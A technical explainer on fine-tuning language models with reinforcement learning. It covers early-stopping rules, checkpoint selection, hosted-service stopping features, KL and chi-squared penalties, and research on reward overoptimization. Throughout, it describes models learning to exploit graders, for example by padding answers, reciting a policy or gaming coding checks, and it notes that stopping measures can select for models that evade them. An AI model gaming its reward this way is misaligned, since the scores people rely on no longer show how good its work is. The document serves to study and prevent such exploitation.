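If quality changes gradually, a checkpoint's score is also evidence about the quality of its neighbours. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

A customer can smooth the validation rewards within one run in the same way. In the security questionnaire run, the rewards at steps 15, 20, 25 and 30 were 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.77. Averaging each reward with its neighbours gives 0.75 at step 20 and 0.76 at both step 25 and step 30, so the last checkpoint's lead over step 25 disappears. Smoothing needs only the logged scores, so it can include checkpoints that the service has deleted. But it blurs sudden changes, such as a collapse between two checkpoints, and it doesn't reduce question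 noise, because all the checkpoints answered the same questions.

The one-standard-error rule, an old statistical convention, is to choose the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. For a training run, that means the earliest such checkpoint, which has usually drifted least. In the same run, the best reward is 0.77. With 300 answers, the standard error is about 0.024, and the rule gives step 20. With 20 answers, the standard error is 0.094, and the rule gives step 10, whose reward is only 0.68.

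Whether that is a good trade depends on the run. The security staff rate step 10 at 0.60 and step 20 at 0.55, so the earlier model is better here. If quality had still been rising, the customer would have given up a real improvement. Chang and colleagues' results don't support preferring early checkpoints in general, since keeping the last one did about as well as any rule they tested. The case for the rule is stronger when the grader is easy to exploit. Using the standard error of the paired difference keeps the rule from choosing too early a checkpoint.

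The customer still needs a separate test set to measure the chosen model. With 100 test questions and a score near 0.675, the standard error can be as large as 0.047, so the 95% interval extends up to about 9 points in each direction. This estimate is imprecise but free of selection bias. The customer can also run the starting model on the same 100 questions, because the paired difference shows more precisely whether training has helped.

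## When should a training run be stopped?

A customer whose scores have stopped improving can end the run, which saves money and time, or let it finish and deploy an earlier checkpoint. Letting it finish doesn't reduce quality as long as the earlier checkpoint still exists at the end. On a service that keeps only the checkpoints with the highest validation reward, the best model may be deleted before the run finishes unless the customer pauses the job to save it.

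The choice also depends on how quickly the scores arrive. An expert who spends three minutes on each of 50 answers needs two and a half hours. In OpenAI's sample log, a step takes about 12 minutes, so a 20-step run would complete another 12 steps before the ratings came back. Expert ratings are therefore suited to choosing among saved checkpoints after the run, while a second grading model usually returns scores soon enough to decide whether to stop a run in progress.

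### Patience rules

Most stopping rules have a setting called patience. With a patience of k, the run stops after k evaluations in a row without a new best score, and the customer keeps the checkpoint with the best score so far. Suppose a run has these scores:

| Step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

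At $25 per step, the rule gives these results:

| Patience | Run ends at step | Checkpoint kept | Its score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Step 30 | 0.63 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 70 | Step 50 | 0.66 | $1,750 |
| 3 | 80 (the planned end) | Step 80 | 0.67 | $2,000 |

With a patience of 2, the customer misses the checkpoint at step 80, which scores 0.67. But if each score averages 100 answers, its lead of 0.01 is about a quarter of a standard error, even when both checkpoints answer the same questions, so it may be noise. A patience of 1 is riskier because a model that really improves by 0.01 between two evaluations of this size still scores lower on the second about 39% of the time, which ends the run.

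Many rules also have a minimum improvement, the amount by which a score must beat the previous best to count as a new best. This prevents tiny, lucky gains from prolonging a run, but a minimum that is too high ends useful runs. With a minimum of 0.04 and a patience of 2, the example run ends at step 50, because 0.66 is only 0.03 above 0.63. The customer should then check which checkpoint the software kept, because step 30 is still the best under this rule, even though step 50 scored higher.

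Patience is measured in evaluations, so the number of steps it allows depends on the interval between them. A patience of 2 allows 20 steps without progress if the customer evaluates every 10 steps, and 40 if every 20. With the longer interval, the customer in this example would see only 0.58, 0.61, 0.65 and 0.67, and no rule would stop the run.

### How much a slower rule gains

Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, compared 14 versions of three rules on 1,296 training runs. The networks were tiny by today's standards and learned from labelled examples, so he measured error, where lower is better. His three rules were:

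- GL (generalization loss) stops when the validation error is more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far.
- UP stops when the validation error has risen at several checks in a row, however small the rises. The checks were five epochs apart.
- PQ divides the generalization loss by the recent progress on the training set and stops when the result passes a threshold. It tolerates a worse validation error while the training error is still falling fast.

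GL is based on how far the score has fallen below its best, whereas UP and patience rules count evaluations. At step 40 of the example run, the score is 3.2% below its best, and at step 70 it is 3.0% below. A 2% threshold would stop the run at step 40, and a 5% threshold would never stop it.

The table gives some of Prechelt's averages, with training time and test error relative to GL at 2%. The last column is the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14 rules.

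| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, 2% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 3 rises | 1.26 | 1.003 | 63% |
| PQ, threshold 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, 8 rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest rules reduced the test error by about 4% compared with the fastest, but took about four times as long. Prechelt recommended fast rules unless such a small improvement is worth the extra time. He also showed why no rule is reliable. One of his validation curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, but stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given an error only about 1% higher after a seventh of the training.

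Prechelt's validation error measured the quality he wanted, so a rule that stopped late could waste time but do no other harm. The same is true for an RFT customer only if they validate with an independent score. Even then, PQ is a poor fit because it delays stopping when the training reward rises quickly. That rise may come from a newly found exploit, in which case the run should stop.

### Stopping on an independent score

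In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for cloud companies that train many customers' models on shared machines. The rule ends a run after k consecutive declines in an independent score, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job. Any rise resets the count, even if the score stays below its best. On the example curve, k = 2 ends the run at step 70, the same step as a patience of 2.

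The rule was tested in a simulation of 200 jobs, 80% of which trained against a reward model. In 60% of those, true quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end. With k = 2, the rule caught 99% of the declining runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the declining runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in both kinds.

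The best k depended on how many evaluations were left after the peak. The simulation evaluated each of these runs after every 15% of its length, so a declining run had only two or three evaluations left after its peak. About 96 runs declined. The rule stopped 93 runs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and 2 with k = 4. With k = 1, it stopped 127, so about 30 of those must have been healthy. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when runs were evaluated after every 5% of their length, compared with 10% at the usual interval and less than 1% at every 30%.

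Noise in the scores made the rule less accurate:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stops that were correct | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

A validation set of about 100 right-or-wrong answers gives noise of around 0.05, and one of fewer than 20 answers gives about 0.12.

These results are probably better than a customer would get. The simulated declines were large, between 0.10 and 0.30, and every healthy run kept improving, whereas many real runs level off. If quality is constant and each score has its own random error, six scores contain two declines in a row about half the time. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the customer shouldn't conclude that the model was exploiting the grader. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test the rule on records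 of real training runs.

### Why optimizing a proxy first helps and then hurts

A customer without an independent score would need a stopping rule based on the reward alone. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a rule from a geometric explanation of overoptimization. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

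A model's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a space with flat boundaries, because no frequency can fall below zero. The true reward and the proxy (the reward used in training) each increase steadily in their own direction through this space, and the angle between the two directions shows how much the rewards disagree.

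A simplified example has two dimensions, correctness x from 0 to 1 and padding y from 0 to 2. Suppose the grader's score is 2x + y because it likes long answers, while the true quality is 2x − y. Training starts at zero and follows the direction in which the grader's score rises fastest, which adds two units of correctness for each unit of padding:

| Point in training | Correctness | Padding | Grader's score | True quality |
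|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The grader's score and true quality both rise at first, because the angle between them (53°) is less than 90°. Once correctness reaches its limit, the model can raise the grader's score only by adding padding, and true quality falls.

The grader's score also rises more slowly after the turn. It gains 2.24 per unit of distance before it and 1 per unit afterwards. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as the signal to stop. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

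gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × strength of the proxy

The strength is the gain per unit of distance when no boundary restricts the movement, here 2.24. The sine comes from geometry. If a boundary forces training to move at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the angle between the movement and the true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ. If that sum exceeds 90°, continuing in the same direction could lower the true reward.

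With θ = 53°, the threshold in the example is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.79. Training continues through the first stretch and stops at the turn, where true quality peaks at 1.5. If the customer had assumed an angle of at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.77, and training would continue until true quality was back at zero. If the grader were perfect and the customer still assumed 53°, training would stop too early, at 2.5 out of a possible 4.

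The rule guarantees that true reward doesn't fall during the run, provided θ is an upper limit. If the gains per unit of distance also shrink steadily, the stopping point gives the best result in the run for the worst true reward that θ allows. In tests on small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, true reward fell late in training in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world.

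RFT customers can rarely use the rule, because they don't know θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, but the estimate has to cover answers the model hasn't written yet. Distance is also hard to measure, because a language model can write too many different texts for anyone to list their frequencies. KL divergence is easier to estimate, but it measures something different. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy score's curve didn't show where quality had peaked.

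### Signals from unusual answers

Some newer methods detect answers unlike those the reward model normally sees. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an outlier measure called MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, a 2023 Meta model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model from the stopped run won more comparisons than models from ordinary runs with or without a KL penalty. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one old model and one judge.

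*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar measure that looks for outliers in the reward model's internal representation of the answers. A customer whose grader is a short program or a hosted language model has no access to such representations. The survey also warns that using a measure to stop training puts optimization pressure on it. The pressure is strong if a developer adds the measure to the training objective. A measure used only to end runs gives the model no training signal, but a customer who restarts training until a run passes is still selecting for models that evade the measure.

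### What hosted services stop automatically

| Service and date of the rules | What ends or pauses the job | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock RFT, April 2026 | Unnamed validation metrics stop improving | Limits cost and overfitting |
| Microsoft Foundry RFT, June 2026 | Training and grading have cost $5,000 | Limits cost |
| Fireworks AI's former managed RFT, undated | Every answer in an epoch gets the same score | Catches a broken grader or set-up |
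| Together AI, supervised and DPO jobs, undated | Validation loss stops improving | Limits cost |

Amazon Bedrock's early stopping rule is the closest to a patience rule for RFT. According to AWS's April 2026 blog post *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, the rule is enabled by default, monitors "validation metrics", and ends training when further improvement seems unlikely. AWS doesn't specify the metrics, the patience, or the minimum improvement. The most likely trigger is the validation reward, which the post presents as the clearest sign of progress.

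AWS's other documentation doesn't settle the question. *RFTHyperParameters*, an undated reference page, lists eight settings, none of which controls early stopping. According to the user guide, training continues until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026), a January draft, suggests using the console's graphs to find a good stopping point. A customer who needs a run of a certain length should therefore ask AWS whether the automatic stop can be turned off.

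Customers can change how often Bedrock evaluates the model. According to the reference page, the interval can be anywhere from 1 to 100 steps. The default is 10 steps or one epoch, whichever is shorter. With 1,000 examples and batches of 128, an epoch takes about 8 steps, so a six-epoch run has about six evaluations by default. If Bedrock's stopping rule counts evaluations, a longer interval would delay stopping.

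A stopping rule based on validation reward can't detect a model that exploits the grader. As the security questionnaire model learns to recite the policy, its validation reward keeps rising, so the rule ends the run only when the model recites the policy every time. By then, the checkpoint with the best reward is one of the worst. To catch the exploit, the customer has to track an independent score and stop the job by hand.

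Together AI's *Early stopping* fully documents a rule that covers only supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The feature is off by default. Its default settings are a patience of 2 evaluations, no minimum improvement and one warm-up evaluation that doesn't count towards the patience. In the company's example, a job planned for 120 steps reaches its lowest validation loss at step 48 and ends at step 72, after two evaluations without improvement. The customer gets the model from step 48 and a refund for the 48 unused steps. In DPO, the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not produce the best answers.

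Microsoft leaves the decision to the customer. In June 2026, it described the evaluations that Foundry runs at regular intervals as "an extra data point for deciding on early stopping". The automatic stop in Fireworks AI's former service didn't detect overoptimization, because a model learning to exploit its grader usually gets a mixture of scores.

### Plateaus that end

On a plateau, the reward stays roughly level, and further training may be a waste of money. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, tried to predict when this happens. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the reward approached its plateau exponentially. In the simplest curve of this kind,

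reward at step t = plateau − (plateau − starting reward) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets the speed. If τ is 20 steps, the model has made 95% of its total gain by step 60, and the next 20 steps add only 3%. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), later work found that τ grows with model size to the power of 0.3, so a model ten times as large would take about twice as long. *Predictable GRPO* considers such curves useful for planning but points out that their values come from fitting the data, not from a theory of how training works.

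Nimmaturi and colleagues found almost no gain in reward after about 80% of one epoch, but AWS reports that models often keep improving for 6 to 12 epochs on small datasets and 3 to 6 on larger ones. An epoch is a poor unit for comparing runs because its length depends on the dataset. With 200 examples and batches of 128, Bedrock completes an epoch in about two steps. Steps are therefore a better unit for planning. A forecast of the reward can help control costs, but it doesn't show whether quality has peaked.

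Some plateaus come before the most important improvement. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes this pattern in 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Nemotron-14B on programming tasks. For a long time, the models hardly ever solved a training problem completely, and then their success rate rose abruptly. A patience rule on the success rate could have ended those runs before the models learned anything useful.

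*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for plateaus in training on problems that take many reasoning steps. Until the model can reliably complete a long chain of steps, almost all its rewards on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Once correct chains become common enough to earn visible reward, the model improves quickly. If the training set mixes easy and hard problems, this can happen several times, with a plateau before each level of difficulty.

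The average score can hide such a plateau. Suppose the model scores 0.90 on the easy half of the validation questions and 0.02 on the hard half. The average stays at 0.46, and a patience rule ends the run. Separate scores for the two halves would show that the model has nearly finished learning the easy questions and has barely started on the hard ones, but not whether a jump will come. The customer can limit the extra steps in advance and check that at least some answers to the hard questions earn a reward, because a group of answers that all score zero gives GRPO no training signal. A plateau at 0.88, like the one in AWS's example run on school mathematics, leaves much less room for a jump.

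A run that is allowed to wait for a jump still needs a stopping rule. On one of the tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved suddenly and levelled off, and then its performance collapsed with further training. A customer who suspends the patience rule during a low plateau should turn it back on as soon as the scores start to rise.

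## What does a KL penalty do, and can it replace early stopping?

At every training step, a KL penalty subtracts more from the reward the further the model has moved from the reference model, so training favours a change only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. Early stopping doesn't limit this drift during the run, so the customer has to end the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint once the drift does harm.

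### The objective and its optimum

With a penalty, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The developer sets the coefficient β before the run. It determines how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, which leaves less room to increase reward.

For a single prompt, we can work out exactly where this leads. Let p(y) be the trained model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the reference model's, and r(y) the reward. The objective is the sum over all answers of

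p(y) × [r(y) − β ln(p(y)/q(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β × p(y) × ln[p(y) / (q(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The products q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper set of probabilities, p\*(y). The objective then becomes

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of p from p\*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is zero if p equals p\* and negative otherwise, so the best possible model is

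p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference model toward high-reward answers. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. DPO starts from the same formula and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

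### A rare exploit and a rare improvement

Suppose the reference model gives a normal answer with reward 0.6 in 99% of cases and stumbles on an exploit with reward 1 in the other 1%. The optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.4/β). If experts would rate the normal answer 0.6 and the exploit 0, the results are:

| β | Exploit's odds multiplied by | Share of exploits | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average quality |
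|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% | 4.3 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0 (no penalty) | no limit | 100% | 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.1, the exploit stops spreading at 36% because its net reward then equals that of the normal answer. The exploit is about 36 times as likely as in the reference model, so the penalty lowers its reward by 0.1 × ln 36, or 0.36, to 0.64. The normal answer is less likely than in the reference model, which raises its reward by 0.04, also to 0.64.

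A rarer exploit needs a weaker penalty to take over, but only moderately weaker, because the threshold for β depends on the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. The 1% exploit makes up more than half of the answers once β falls below about 0.087. For an exploit with the same reward advantage that the reference model uses once in a million answers, the threshold is about 0.029. At β = 0.04, such an exploit takes over if the reference model uses it more than about once in 22,000 answers. A weak penalty therefore mostly delays an exploit, although a model that never writes the exploit during training can't learn it.

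The table would look the same, apart from the last column, if the rare answer were a real improvement. At β = 0.5, a much better explanation that the reference model writes 1% of the time would also rise only to 2%. The penalty depends on how probable an answer was under the reference model, not on whether it is good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about training with automatic checkers, that the penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps an exploit rare only if the exploit was rare to begin with and the KL divergence stays small. The exploit that starts at 1% can reach at most about 5.5% of answers at a divergence of 0.05 nats, and about 36% at 1 nat.

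*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this trade-off. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks with a grader it could exploit, and without a penalty it did so in up to 49.8% of its answers. A stronger ordinary KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. When the researchers instead penalized drift from the starting model's default persona, they suppressed the exploit and kept the accuracy gains. The choice of reference for the penalty may therefore matter a good deal.

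Weak penalties also don't make up for a poor grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared an ordinary rubric reward with a redesigned one at four values of β, averaging three runs for each. The redesigned reward led by 10.8 points without a penalty, 11.1 at β = 0.005, 20.1 at 0.01 and 4.3 at 0.04. The lead at 0.04 may be smaller because the penalty reduced exploitation of the ordinary rubric, or because it held back both models.

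A β that worked for one grader can't be reused for a grader with a different scale. If a customer changes the scores from 0–1 to 0–10, the same β becomes ten times weaker relative to the rewards. In GRPO, the penalty's relative strength also varies between groups, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.40, like the four answers about the security team, β = 0.1 acts roughly like 0.04 on the original scale. In a nearly tied group with a standard deviation of 0.05, it acts like 0.005, so the penalty is weakest where the rewards barely distinguish the answers.

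### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require adding up over every text the model could write. Training software instead estimates it from the tokens the model actually wrote, using each token's probability under both models. If ratio stands for the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's, the two most common estimates for a token are:

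- **K1** = −ln(ratio)
- **K3** = ratio − 1 − ln(ratio)

In the earlier example, training moved the model from 50% "yes" and 50% "needs review" to 90% and 10%, a divergence of 0.37 nats. Treating each answer as one token gives:

| Token written | How often | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 90% | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| needs review | 10% | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both averages are correct because the extra term in K3, ratio − 1, averages to zero. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO uses K3 because it varies less and is never negative. The reduction in variance is largest when the models are close. If training had moved the model only from 50/50 to 55/45, K3's standard deviation would be about 150 times smaller than K1's. At 90/10, the two standard deviations are about equal.

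Even if the KL estimate is correct on average, using it in training may not move the model in the right direction. The developer can add the estimate to the reward or to the loss, which is the quantity that each update directly reduces. If it goes into the reward, the algorithm treats it like any other part of the score. If it goes into the loss, the software calculates how changing the weights would change the estimate for the tokens already written, but ignores that changing the weights also changes which tokens the model will write. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found a number of open-source projects that put the estimate in the loss this way, and showed that doing so generally doesn't minimize the KL divergence.

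Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with exact rewards and values of β between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimate | Place | Correct direction on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
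| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average. It lowers the probability of every token the model writes, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so these changes cancel out and leave only noise. The 90/10 example suggests why K3 in the reward is worse. "Needs review" has become too rare, so a penalty should make it more common. K1 in the reward does this, because its value of −1.61 acts as a bonus. K3 instead penalizes the answer by 2.39, which makes it rarer still and pushes the model further from the reference.

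K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, moves the model toward the reference but measures the divergence in the other direction, weighting tokens by the reference model's probabilities, which changes how much a given β restrains the model. For the 1% exploit, with one-token answers and β = 0.1, the objective is highest when about 75% of answers are exploits, compared with 36% under the standard penalty. A customer who switches training libraries and keeps the same β may therefore get a much weaker penalty.

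The choice affected the results even when training was stable. Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training task (both are relative gains). For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. These results cover two models and one kind of training task, but K1 in the reward scored higher for both models.

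Developers have proposed other corrections. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a recommendation to use K2, half the square of ln(ratio), which is slightly inaccurate as an estimate but behaves better in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps K3 but corrects for answers having been written by a slightly older version of the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 when the model wrote it, and has a probability of 0.001 now and 0.5 under the reference model. Ordinary K3 is then about 493, so this one token could dominate an update. The correction multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current to the old probability, here 0.01, which reduces it to about 5.

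To save time, large training systems often generate answers with a model that is several updates behind the one being trained. In such runs, Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized training that was unstable without one, provided they used one of the two stable combinations. A penalty can therefore help even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### The penalty in the 2022 experiment

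Anything that limits drift will reduce overoptimization if the run would otherwise go too far. A KL penalty is better than stopping early only if it produces a better model than an unpenalized checkpoint with the same drift. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating their reinforcement learning runs with several penalties, using a language model and a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters.

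At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. Runs with a strong penalty levelled off at a lower divergence, and their gold scores levelled off too, much as if someone had stopped a run without a penalty at that point. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other runs.

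This effect could mislead an RFT customer who compares a penalized run with an unpenalized one by validation reward. The penalized model may have a higher reward at the same drift without being any better.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, which slows drift from the starting model. They couldn't explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The result also comes from older models and a learned reward, so it shows only that a penalty can be redundant.

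They also point out that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has been optimised against the grader. Some changes, such as a new greeting in every answer, increase the divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while barely increasing the divergence.

### When the grader makes extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the grader occasionally makes enormous errors. They model the reward as true quality plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Very large errors are exponentially rare when the distribution is light-tailed, and still rare but less so when it is heavy-tailed.

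Suppose the model gives an answer with a reward of t a fraction 1/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 1 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) × ln[(1/t) / (reference probability of such a reward)]

How the cost changes as t grows depends on the tail:

| Reward t | KL divergence if the reference probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
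|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain an arbitrarily large reward with almost no drift by producing ever more extreme answers, while its true quality stays at the reference model's level. A penalty on drift can't prevent this, because there is hardly any drift to penalize. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

More encouragingly, they also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best model under the penalty improves without limit as the penalty weakens. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice. For example, a grader that overrates padding makes larger errors on worse answers.

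To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, and so did most of the scores of 30,000 random token sequences, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Both reward models are small and date from before 2025, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

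The catastrophic case can't occur if the reward has an upper limit, as with a typical RFT grader that scores from 0 to 1. A customer whose grader returns a number with no upper limit, such as simulated profit or the number of matching facts, can get the same protection by capping it. Ordinary overoptimization can still occur with a capped reward. In the two-answer example, no reward exceeded 1, but quality still fell to almost zero at β = 0.05.

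### A chi-squared penalty

If an ordinary KL penalty is too lenient toward answers the reference model rarely gives, a developer can use one that charges more for them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of

trained probability / reference probability − 1

For an answer that has become 36 times as likely, KL divergence counts ln 36, or about 3.6, while chi-squared divergence counts 35.

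In the two-answer example, subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence, a simplified form of their penalty, leaves the exploit at 1.4% for β = 0.5 and at 3% for β = 0.1. With the KL penalty, the same change in β raised it from 2% to 36%. The two β scales aren't directly comparable, but the chi-squared penalty is clearly less sensitive to a poor choice of β. However, it suppresses a rare improvement just as strongly as a rare exploit.

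The argument for it rests on a theorem. Let c be the correlation between the grader's score and true quality over the reference model's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each score. Then

gain in true quality ≥ (1/c) × [gain in reward − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared divergence)]

If c is 0.8, the reward gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, true quality must have risen by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower limit is −0.25, so quality may have fallen. A better grader has a higher c and needs a smaller penalty.

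A customer could estimate c by having experts rate the starting model's answers, but a sample of 100 would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties, including one experiment with a language model, a small reward model as the grader and a larger one as the true reward:

| Training | True reward (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 |
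| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty, best coefficient | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty, best coefficient | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented a severe collapse. The chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models. The researchers chose the best coefficients by the true reward, which RFT customers can't see without an independent score. The comparison also doesn't include an early checkpoint from the unpenalized run, so it doesn't show that a penalty beats early stopping.

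The same study found a greater weakness in tasks with many consecutive decisions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on individual decisions didn't improve on the starting behaviour, because small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels. A penalty on changes in how often the system reached each situation worked much better. The two methods are equivalent for single answers from a chatbot, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that they could differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

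### Drift and forgetting

A penalty might also protect abilities that the grader doesn't score. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how drift relates to forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

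The reinforcement-learning models learned the new tasks while their scores on other tasks hardly changed. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task had forgotten much more. In both groups, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

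The researchers argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution near the starting point because it trains on answers the model already gives fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward example answers it would hardly ever have written. In the image experiment, they could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

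This supports measuring drift, but it isn't evidence for a KL penalty, because none of the reinforcement learning runs used one. The models in those runs forgot little without a penalty, although Phan and colleagues' findings suggest that this may not hold for long runs.

The link between drift and forgetting is also less regular than the first study suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between them across its models, methods and datasets, so drift accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models with a larger KL divergence had forgotten less. If two checkpoints have similar independent scores, it is reasonable to choose the one with less drift, but directly testing the abilities the customer cares about is more reliable.

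### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many developers who train reasoning models with exact rewards no longer use a KL penalty. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that also introduced the problem set Shafayat and colleagues used. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. To avoid reward hacking, the researchers also chose to compute the reward with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one.

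The formula for the optimum shows how much a strong penalty could limit improvement in this setting. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimal policy solves the problem about 96% of the time with β = 0.1, but less than 1% of the time with β = 0.5. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues more generally that the standard penalty keeps a model from exploring solutions the reference model would hardly ever find.

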